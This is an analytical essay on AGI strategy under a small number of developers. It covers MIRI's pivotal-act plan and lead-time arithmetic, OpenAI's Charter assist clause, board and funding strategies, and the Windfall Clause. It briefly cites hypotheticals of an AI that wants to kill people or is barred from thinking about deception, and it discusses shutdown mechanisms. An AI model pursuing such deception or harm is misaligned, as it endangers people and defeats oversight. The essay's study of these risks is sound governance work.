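The plan requires a clear leader, which a small field doesn't guarantee. Let *L* be the leader's lead over its nearest rival, *D* the extra time it takes to make the AGI safe, and *A* the time it takes to carry out the pivotal act. The plan works only if *L* is greater than *D* + *A*. If safety work adds six months and the lead is three months, a reckless rival finishes three months before the careful leader, even if they are the only two projects in the world. With the same six months of safety work, a leader with thirty-nine rivals that is a year ahead of the nearest has six months left for the act.

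Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, proposed a minimum for *D*. He compared a project that cuts every corner with one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25 per cent. Given the same ideas and similar computing power, the careful project should normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The minimum difference is therefore six months if the reckless project needs one year, and two years if it needs four or more.

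Yudkowsky supported this mainly with comparisons to other fields. Some NASA teams wrote almost error-free code, but at about 100 times the usual cost per line, and rockets would be far cheaper to design if engineers didn't have to prevent explosions. These examples make it very plausible that safety takes extra work, but they are weaker evidence that it takes extra time, because several are about money, and a rich project can sometimes pay to go faster. His better argument is that some of the extra steps are hard to speed up. People have to inspect each change, long tests have to finish, and the team has to stop and find the cause whenever something strange happens.

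Soares described the delays more concretely in July 2017, in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company that could have its AI improving itself within a year if it didn't care about the consequences, and listed 17 kinds of discovery that might force it to rebuild large parts of the system. For instance, the developers might forbid the AI to think about deceiving people, then find that it can no longer ask clarifying questions. To use invented figures, if each of the 17 had a one in four chance of happening and caused a three-month delay, the average total delay would be about 13 months. This fits the preface to the list, which calls for a lead of more than a year.

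When he published the list, Soares warned that it was narrow and that the real difficulty would come earlier. Developers might see signs that their AI wanted to kill people and have no idea how to change it. In that case *D* could be many years, and no realistic lead would be long enough.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how the number of projects affects the chance of a sufficient lead. Suppose each project, working at full speed, would finish at a random time within the same five years. With *n* projects, the chance that the first finishes more than *d* months before the second is (1 − *d*/60)^*n*.

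| Lead needed | 2 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects | 40 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 81% | 59% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 12 months | 64% | 33% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 24 months | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

A small field helps a great deal, but it isn't enough. Even with two projects, the leader has a two-year lead only about a third of the time. The leader also has to be careful. If only one of five projects is careful, and each is equally likely to be first, the careful one has about a 7 per cent chance of leading by at least a year. The model probably overstates these chances, since the leading laboratories have recently been only a few months apart.

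MIRI's plan also gives up part of what makes a lead decisive in the single-winner version, where the leader pulls away by improving its AI as fast as possible. Under MIRI's plan, the leader stops at the minimum capability the plan requires, then spends months on safety while its rivals continue at full speed.

### Leaks, and rivals who rebuild

In "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", Yudkowsky expected at least one year in which the leader's AGI would be too unsafe to use for a pivotal act but powerful enough to destroy the world if somebody removed its safeguards. He thought a leak of the code during that year would be fatal. Even if only the main ideas leaked, others might be able to build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour.

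In a later discussion he doubted that a company could keep its ideas secret if 150 people knew them. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the main idea in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 78 per cent. With a group of ten it would be about 10 per cent. But a small group can't easily run a project that needs hundreds of engineers, and its members can still leave for a rival. Ideas can also be stolen. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, American frontier research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China.

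The last condition, that the leader can stop its rivals, is hard to meet with a single act, because the effect has to last as long as the danger does. If a project only damaged its rivals' equipment, they would replace it, and governments would probably treat the project as an enemy. One critic of the plan concluded that the team would have to become something like a world government, and doubted that an AI able to manage this safely would be much easier to build than a fully trustworthy one. Defenders replied that the act needn't be military or provoke governments, though they described their own examples as sketches rather than workable proposals.

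### Critch's objection to the intention

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, criticised the plan in two essays in 2022. He was more concerned with what happens to a project that intends to carry out a pivotal act than with whether the act would work. To shut down all other AGI projects by force, the project would need staff willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its managers would then have to wonder whether one of these people might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against them. Other laboratories would fear the project and hurry to finish first.

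If this objection is right, the project's lead could be shorter than the plan assumes. A rival frightened enough to cut three months from its schedule would reduce a nine-month lead to six. A project that recruits people for their willingness to break rules may also be more likely to leak.

Critch thought the usual argument for a pivotal act made a simple mistake in concluding that whoever built AGI should use it to stop other projects just because it could. He thought a company would probably have other surprising capabilities long before it had AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI. Critch agreed that humanity should have an emergency way to shut down runaway AI systems, but he didn't think AI companies should be the ones planning to use it.

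In the second essay he proposed pursuing the same kind of result through what he called a pivotal process. Many states and companies would each do part of the work, for example by making the internet more secure and installing emergency shut-off equipment in their own territory. He admitted that this would be harder to coordinate than a single act, but thought it safer and, in the end, more feasible.

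John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating it and had seen frightening demonstrations, but hadn't banned it. He asked why a demonstration of AI would work any better. The example is good but not entirely one-sided, because the United States paused federal funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017 and again in 2025. Governments do sometimes act, though late and only in part.

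Wentworth also thought Critch had answered the wrong question. He accepted that planning a pivotal act would cause problems, but thought the right question was whether it reduced the risk of extinction more than the alternative did. He thought it made success several orders of magnitude more likely, though he gave no calculation. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without counting the harm done beforehand by intending it. After a year in which politicians had begun to take AI risk seriously, Wentworth conceded that his prediction deserved somewhat less credit, but noted that nobody had banned the research.

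Others doubted that the intention would make much difference, because companies already had strong reasons to race. This is probably right about commercial rivals, but it is less convincing about a government, which could respond with force if it learned of a private plan to disable its AI projects. One reader suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning project should carry one out if it found itself able to.

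Yudkowsky objected that Critch's process sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. Bensinger was happy to discuss pivotal processes but didn't want people to treat pivotal acts as unmentionable. He thought that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2 to 5 per cent chance it would be a process. Kulveit, who was on the other side of the debate, gave almost the same figure for planned pivotal acts.

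### From one project to an international halt

By September 2021 Yudkowsky had lost most of his hope in the plan. In an online discussion that MIRI published, he said the outlook was grim mainly for technical rather than social reasons. Even in a much better social situation, he said, "a handful of socially coordinated projects" could do nothing to prevent somebody else from building a fatal AGI "3 months or 2 years later". He thought the same of a handful of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

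He had come to believe that *D*, in the condition above, was longer than any lead a project was likely to have. He expected DeepMind to reach AGI first and a second laboratory to follow about a year later. If the second was Anthropic, it too might hold back. But within two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another. One of them would push it too far, so having only a few builders at the start gave no lasting protection.

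He still expected AI to gain capability fast. In the same discussion he said that fairly simple systems had improved so quickly with more computing power that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued against Hanson. But this also meant that AI might pass human level before it began to improve itself, so he found it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at an impressive level short of superintelligence. He wasn't sure that this would help. A longer pause would give the leader more time for safety work, but it would also give rivals more time to catch up and spies more time to steal the code.

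Yudkowsky still saw value in coordination. He wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep dangerous discoveries secret without harming their careers, and he advised any laboratory that wanted to avoid destroying the world to work with whoever was in the lead. He thought even one extra year was worth having, in case an unexpected breakthrough made alignment possible. But he was wary of stirring up public fear, because he thought officials might treat it as a reason for their own country to build AGI first.

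In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI wanted the major governments to agree on an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people or, if they weren't ready for that, to at least prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Bourgon explained that until shortly before then, MIRI had thought such an agreement so difficult that it had more hope in an aligned AI that would stop others from building dangerous ones.

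MIRI had changed its mind because it had become even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and because the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide moratorium, had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum later that year by asking everyone present how likely they thought a doomsday was. Bourgon still considered a halt very unlikely, though less unlikely than the other plans he knew of. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research and shouldn't count on substantial regulation within one to three years.

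The new strategy kept the first part of the 2017 chain, in which humanity ends the immediate danger and then takes its time. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to use that time to make people more intelligent, so that their successors could solve alignment, and Arbital had already listed human enhancement as a possible pivotal act. But a halt requires governments that can find and stop everyone who might build AGI, for decades if necessary. It doesn't require a careful project in the lead or a trustworthy AGI. MIRI's plan now depends on a few governments instead of a single winning project, and the governments' task gets harder as the price of building AGI falls.

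## OpenAI's founding and its promise to assist a rival

MIRI hoped one careful project would pull far ahead. OpenAI's founders also believed one project might pull ahead, but they expected it to be Google's, and they started their own laboratory to prevent that. This gave Google a competitor and made a race more likely. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a suitable project that came close to AGI first. This promise, known as the assist clause, was meant to limit the danger of such a race.

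### A laboratory against one winner

When Altman first proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, he wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. The founders soon described a broader aim than replacing one winner with another. In November Brockman hoped to shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". In December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the launch announcement's opening lines, and both opposed concentrated power. Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

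Musk thought the danger from DeepMind was close. In February 2016 he guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 per cent. Three days later he complained about its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he told an assistant that no one company or person should control AI, and that this was "why we created OpenAI".

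In his March 2016 draft for *Wired*'s fact checker, Brockman proposed addressing the danger by having many about equally capable agents keep one another in check. This works only while the agents stay roughly equal, so it depended on the single-winner version of the assumption being wrong. Brockman added that he didn't have all the answers and that OpenAI might sometimes need to hold back a dangerous technology.

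The founders were more willing to share the benefits of AI than the decisions about it. Altman's plan of November 2015 required the consent of a board, initially Altman, Musk and Sutskever, to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In 2017, when the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, they had to settle who would control it. Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, noted that the one thing Brockman and Sutskever insisted on was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that his share of the votes would shrink as the board grew. He expected a board of about 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", and wanted a quarter of the influence on it.

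A week later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that this structure gave him a path to absolute control of AGI, even if he didn't want that now. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes their reminder that Musk feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also doubted that their freedom to resign would restrain him, because the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw and he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. The next day Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

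Both sides argued as if whoever controlled the first company to build AGI might control the world. If so, founding a rival to DeepMind had not removed the danger of dictatorship, because whoever controlled the rival could become a dictator too. It had also added a competitor that might lead DeepMind to hurry. The Charter, which OpenAI published seven months after this dispute, offered a way to end the race without OpenAI having to win it.

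### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI put the assist clause in the long-term safety section of its Charter. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to make AGI benefit everyone.

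OpenAI's leaders decide whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, because the Charter names no other judge and sets no test. They also have the most to lose from saying yes. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, but Brockman and Sutskever had written months earlier that they feared a dictatorship under its leader. They could have rejected DeepMind on that ground alone, however much safety research it did.

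The meaning of "comes close" is also unclear. The words "before we do" suggest that the rival has to get there first, so the clause would not apply if OpenAI were ahead or level. Outsiders may not be able to tell who is ahead. In the same Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. If its rivals did the same, the leader would be hardest to identify when the clause mattered most.

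The suggested trigger is more precise, although "typical" and "might" leave OpenAI free to choose another. It depends on a kind of forecast that is hard to check. Musk's guess about DeepMind took almost the same form, and nobody can yet say whether it was wrong, because an event with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. Sutskever's forecast of July 2017 implied that AGI might arrive in as little as six to eight years. If OpenAI had believed him, it would have had to start looking for a project to assist between 2021 and 2023.

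"Success" could mean building any AGI or building a safe one. Suppose a rival has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, but the AGI would be safe in only half of those cases. The rival passes the test on the first reading but fails it on the second, because its chance of building safe AGI is only 30 per cent.

The promise to assist could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over OpenAI's computers, staff and unpublished methods. "Stop competing" is similarly vague. OpenAI could stop training larger models but keep selling its existing ones, which would still earn it money and leave it free to resume competing at any time, or it could give its best model and most of its staff to the rival, which would effectively be a merger. OpenAI left these choices to an agreement that it would have to negotiate with its main competitor in what might be the last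 two years before AGI.

### Why the clause suits a small field

The value of one project's withdrawal depends on how many others remain. The race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built in 2013 gives a rough idea of how much. Their simplest case assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, that the teams are fully hostile, and that risk-taking counts for as much as skill. In that case, the risk of disaster changes as follows when one team leaves.

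| Teams at the start | Risk before one leaves | Risk after one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% |

A single withdrawal ends a race between two teams but makes almost no difference in a race among ten. The table leaves out the help the departing team gives the leader, which could matter more than the withdrawal itself if it lengthens the leader's lead. But the leader would still have to worry about every remaining competitor, since OpenAI's Charter commits only OpenAI.

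OpenAI also has to be able to tell which project is ahead. This was easier to imagine in 2018, when DeepMind had far more money and computing power than OpenAI. But the Charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI thought policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Staying there would give OpenAI something to offer the leader, but it also makes it less likely that any rival will be clearly ahead.

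The clause also depends on the race having a recognisable last stage. If takeoff is very fast and starts in somebody's basement, nobody outside will have two years' warning. If progress is gradual, companies release a slightly better product every few months, and no particular release marks the point at which OpenAI should stop. The clause fits a case in between, where AGI is a clear endpoint and outsiders can see a project approaching it.

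Finally, the rival has to accept the help. It might fear leaks if hundreds of a competitor's staff arrived, or suspect that OpenAI was trying to learn its methods. Personal history could add to the distrust. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to handle the risks of AI, so Anthropic, the project most likely to meet the Charter's description, has unusually strong reasons to distrust an offer of help from OpenAI.

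### Several developers nearly level

The clause is hard to apply in December 2026 because several developers are close together. Suppose OpenAI accepts that Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and that Anthropic has exactly an even chance of building AGI within two years. If that chance builds up at a steady rate, and OpenAI is following the same path three months behind, OpenAI's own chance over the same two years is about 45 per cent. Nobody can forecast AGI accurately enough to tell 50 per cent from 45. On these figures, the clause might require OpenAI to stop competing even though its own chance of building AGI was nearly as good as Anthropic's.

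If "success" means being the first to build AGI, the clause may never apply when developers are evenly matched, whereas on the other reading it could apply to several rivals at about the same time. If there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and four developers are equally likely to be first, each has only a 20 per cent chance of success. To reach the Charter's suggested trigger, one of them would need almost a 63 per cent chance of being first if AGI is built in that time.

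If both Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the conditions, OpenAI would also have to choose between them, because it promised to assist "this project", in the singular. Helping one of two evenly matched rivals could make the other hurry. If OpenAI were slightly ahead, the clause would not require it to do anything, even though the danger of a race would be just as great.

Some people publicly called on OpenAI to invoke the clause in 2026. Their case is stronger on the clause's purpose than on its wording, because OpenAI said in 2018 that it feared a race with little time for precautions. But even if OpenAI sincerely meant to keep its promise, it could reply that no rival had come close to building AGI "before we do", and that its withdrawal would leave several competitors still racing.

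### Reaffirmed in 2023

OpenAI became more commercial soon after it published the Charter. According to Kahn (2019), it was founded as a stand against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful technology, but in July 2019 it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI kept the assist clause through this change. When it set up its capped-profit company, the operating agreement put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles before any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff, later quoted the agreement as evidence that this priority was a contractual duty.

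The Microsoft deal also included a clause about AGI, which is easy to confuse with the assist clause but concerned who could sell AGI, not helping a rival to build it. The clause said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced how its wording changed over the years and found that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

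In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from February 2023, OpenAI mentioned the assist clause as one of the ways it had tried to give itself good incentives. It said the clause was about assisting other organisations to advance safety instead of racing with them late in AGI development. This summary omits the original conditions that the other project be value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI before OpenAI. OpenAI also proposed that the most advanced projects agree to limit how quickly they increased the computing used for new models, and expected that it would be important to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Such coordination wouldn't need a clear leader, so it suits evenly matched projects better than the assist clause does.

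### The approach to Anthropic

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and came closer than ever to joining a competitor. The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* first reported the approach. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cites two people briefed on the matter, who said the board had asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined both.

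The Information reported that Sutskever, who was on the board, later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, which might have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. According to Marketing AI Institute, the talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles", probably related to both companies' agreements with investors. Sutskever said that Helen Toner, another board member, had suggested the merger, but she publicly disputed this.

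The board seems to have been looking for a new chief executive rather than invoking the assist clause. OpenAI, which had released GPT-4 that March, was generally thought to be ahead of Anthropic, so the clause wouldn't have applied. Still, the episode shows how hard it would be to reach a real agreement to assist. Many people at the two companies had worked together before, and the companies had at least some interest in combining, but they couldn't do it within a few days. A planned handover two years before AGI would allow more time for contracts, but both companies now have many more investors to satisfy.

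### What the attorneys general preserved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the non-profit as a minority shareholder in a separate company. The proposal didn't mention the Charter, and opponents feared that the promise to assist a rival would disappear. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the Charter puts OpenAI's mission ahead of its competitive and financial goals, and quotes an earlier account of that mission: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

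In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to challenge the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. One commitment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees that the company will publish the Charter. Either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both consent in writing.

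Lawyers who had fought the original plan were pleased but cautious. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, calls the promise "binding". Whitmer himself thought only that the Charter would guide the company and the attorneys general who supervise it, and he would have liked some of it in the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer signed, explains that the assist clause would have to be in the certificate to legally bind the company.

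This more cautious reading fits the documents better. The California agreement lists which changes the company needs the non-profit's approval to make, and which require 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Changes to the OpenAI Charter are on neither list. An attorney general might well sue if OpenAI deleted the clause, but would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI had broken it, because OpenAI could answer that the rival wasn't value-aligned or wasn't close enough to building AGI.

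Another commitment may indirectly support the assist clause. On matters of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. There is a good argument that this rule covers a decision to invoke the clause, because the clause is in the Charter's section on safety. A committee of the non-profit can also halt the release of a model, but that power does not let it give OpenAI's technology to a competitor. The committee had only four part-time members and no permanent staff when Whitmer gave his interview in November 2025.

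The restructuring also made it harder for OpenAI to leave the race completely. Microsoft now keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032 and can sell it independently. If OpenAI stopped competing with a rival in 2027 and started assisting it, Microsoft could still compete with that rival using much of the same technology.

### Missing from the 2026 principles

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on OpenAI's website on 26 April, sets out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause is not among them. Desmarais concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

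OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles but did not withdraw the Charter, which contains it. The Charter page still included the whole clause in June 2026 and in mid-August, almost four months after the new principles came out, and the agreement with California requires the company to publish the Charter. The new principles don't explain how they relate to the Charter, which leaves OpenAI's position unclear even though Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change.

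Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is weaker than the assist clause in one way, because OpenAI would stay in the race. It could apply when nobody is clearly ahead, though, and it covers a pause in OpenAI's own work, which the assist clause doesn't require if OpenAI is leading. But it has no suggested trigger, so it is even easier to put off.

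The principles address the same fear that led to OpenAI's founding. In them, Altman preferred a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Earlier that month, as Desmarais recounts, he had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that his alternative is broad access for users rather than many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain one of very few builders and still describe the result as decentralised. In Brockman's 2016 version, the many agents had to be about equally capable. Agents rented from OpenAI might meet that condition, but the customers renting them could do little to check OpenAI itself.

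Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that by September 2026 the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Amodei had just called, with Altman's support, for the industry to slow down, and he wanted the government to mediate or at least enable such cooperation. Competition law is one reason to want this, because competition authorities exist to prevent agreements in which one large company stops competing with another. The assist clause might therefore need a government's permission as well as a willing rival.

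### A useful promise that was hard to enforce

The best argument for the clause is that it made it easier for OpenAI's leaders to justify stepping aside. The board could cite a public promise and, from 2019 until the restructuring, a contract that put the Charter's principles above profit. Investors who sued would have had to explain why they had ignored both. The clause also gave employees and the attorneys general a standard for criticising OpenAI. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions the office had won.

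The promise might also have made rivals less fearful. In the 2013 race model, halving the teams' enmity reduces the risk as much as halving their number. By promising to assist a careful rival, OpenAI declared that it wouldn't mind losing to one. If competitors had believed this and felt the same way, they would all have had less reason to cut corners, even if nobody ever invoked the clause. But there is little sign that they believed it, and OpenAI gave them few reasons to. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain was still asking for any information about how OpenAI would put the promise into practice.

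However, the clause allowed OpenAI to stop competing but didn't force it to. OpenAI would judge the rival, estimate the odds and negotiate the terms, and it faced no penalty for deciding that the conditions weren't met. It would also be most tempted to decide that when AGI was close, which is when the clause was meant to apply and when the company's shares would be worth the most. The dismissal of Altman suggests that even a willing board would have great trouble handing the whole company's work to a competitor if the staff resisted. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

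The objection about enforcement seems right, but it applies to almost any promise a company makes only to itself. A stricter version could have named an outside judge and published a test for the trigger, but it would still have relied on a single leader appearing among a few contenders. When several developers are equally advanced, a promise to slow down is worth much more if they all make it together. By November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was proposing limits for the leading laboratories to agree on. It also argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is closer to Brockman's view in 2016 than to the fear of a race that motivated the assist clause.

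## Strategies that relied on influencing a handful of companies

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival applied only to OpenAI. Meanwhile, funders, researchers and governments were looking for ways to influence the leading developers, either by helping a careful one get ahead or by persuading all of them to accept the same restraints. Both strategies are practical only if there are few enough important developers to approach one by one.

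### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. This was more than a fifth of all the donations the non-profit ever raised. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

Open Philanthropy (2017) justified its grant to OpenAI mainly by the partnership rather than by what the money would pay for. It wanted to be close to any of the "small number of existing organizations" in industry that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, advancing the research and employing top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit best. Vicarious might also have fitted, but it published too little to be sure. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably have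 far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing the risks.

This strategy depends on a mild form of the few-builders assumption, that whoever builds AGI will already be among the leaders when the funder chooses, though there need not be a single winner. Open Philanthropy seems to have known that the field might change, because it planned to ask in later reviews whether OpenAI still looked like "one of the few leading AI research groups".

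The strategy becomes less useful as more projects have a serious chance of building AGI first. If OpenAI is one of two equally likely projects, a seat on its board has a 50% chance of giving some influence over the project that succeeds. With ten equally likely projects, the chance falls to 10%. Open Philanthropy also hoped to make safety research more respectable outside OpenAI, which could still work if there were many projects.

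Karnofsky, one of the outsiders, had close personal ties to people at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the grant announcement that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years later, the Amodeis helped found Anthropic and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board.

From the start, critics thought the grant was a mistake. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, described it as buying a board seat. He thought OpenAI was probably not working on anything very relevant to superintelligence, in which case it would draw attention and money away from groups that were, such as MIRI. His view of OpenAI's work now looks wrong, since its research turned out to matter a great deal. Defenders of the grant say Karnofsky kept safety on the board's agenda, but it is hard to judge whether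 the seat did any good because nobody can show what OpenAI would have done without him.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's founders wanted to run a leading laboratory themselves. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that safety research needs the most capable models and an organisation that prioritises safety. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how a method changes as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from large models. Renting access to another company's system isn't enough, because some of this work involves examining a model's internals and retraining it.

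The obvious drawback is that another frontier laboratory can make everybody go faster. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and began releasing it only when the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

As an argument about research, this barely depends on the few-projects assumption. Anthropic could discover a better safety method in a field of forty developers, and the other thirty-nine could use it. The argument depends more on whether they would. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objected that the essay didn't discuss why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He said it also didn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders and staff,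 all of whom would be under heavy pressure to speed up.

The number of outside developers matters most in what Anthropic called the pessimistic scenario, where nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's role would then be to prove the danger and warn others. One laboratory might be enough to prove it, but every developer capable of building such a system would have to stop.

In a document for investors that TechCrunch covered in April 2023, Anthropic reportedly predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". According to Slashdot's summary of the coverage, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best of the time.

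Some readers took "anyone" to mean newcomers, and others thought it included OpenAI. The first reading adds a date to the assumption that only a few projects could build advanced AI. The second is close to the assumption that a single project would win, although several companies could share the lead. Either prediction would appeal to investors, which is a reason to discount it.

In the plan, Anthropic expected its model to need about 10^25 operations, but twelve developers had reached that scale by the middle of 2025. The prediction about later cycles could still come true, particularly if the leaders speed up their research with models they don't share. In December 2026, though, several developers were still close together.

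The belief that a careful company should lead can itself cause a race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. This is one departing employee's account, but that belief gives every company whose staff hold it a reason to hurry, even though at most one of those companies can be right.

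### Promising to share a windfall

Other proposals would have bound every leading company to the same rule. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative AI breakthrough could produce them. They worried that such profits might go to "a very small number of actors".

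Under their preliminary scheme, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It owes 1 per cent of the profits between that point and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above. Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

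A promise to share windfall profits costs a company much less in expectation while the windfall is still unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put a company's chance in 2019 of ever earning such profits at 1 per cent. After discounting for the long wait, the expected cost of all future payments was about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. If the chance were 50 per cent, the expected cost would be fifty times as high, so companies have far more reason to refuse once a windfall looks likely.

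Each company's share depends on its own profits, so the total falls steeply when several companies divide the same windfall.

| Companies dividing $5 trillion equally | Profits of each | Total they owe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 trillion | $488 billion |
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $45 billion |
| 10 | $500 billion | $23 billion |
| 20 | $250 billion | Nothing |

The scheme works best if a single company makes enormous profits. Two companies that split those profits equally would together owe less than a tenth as much, although their shareholders might be just as rich. Lower thresholds would fix this but would also put signatories at more of a disadvantage against companies that hadn't signed.

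O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to stay competitive with outsiders, and the scheme achieves this fairly well while every company is small. Signatories pay nothing until their profits are huge, so a thousand small companies could refuse to sign without doing harm. But a single outsider defeats the purpose if it is the company that makes those profits. Investors might even prefer that company, because it could keep everything it earned.

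A tax would avoid this problem within one country, and O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that it might be better overall. They favoured the clause partly because it needed the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and because the money could cross borders. They also worried that companies would escape through loopholes or creative accounting.

### Safety frameworks and early commitments

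Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published the first such framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Under these frameworks, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its new models for them. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards before it goes further.

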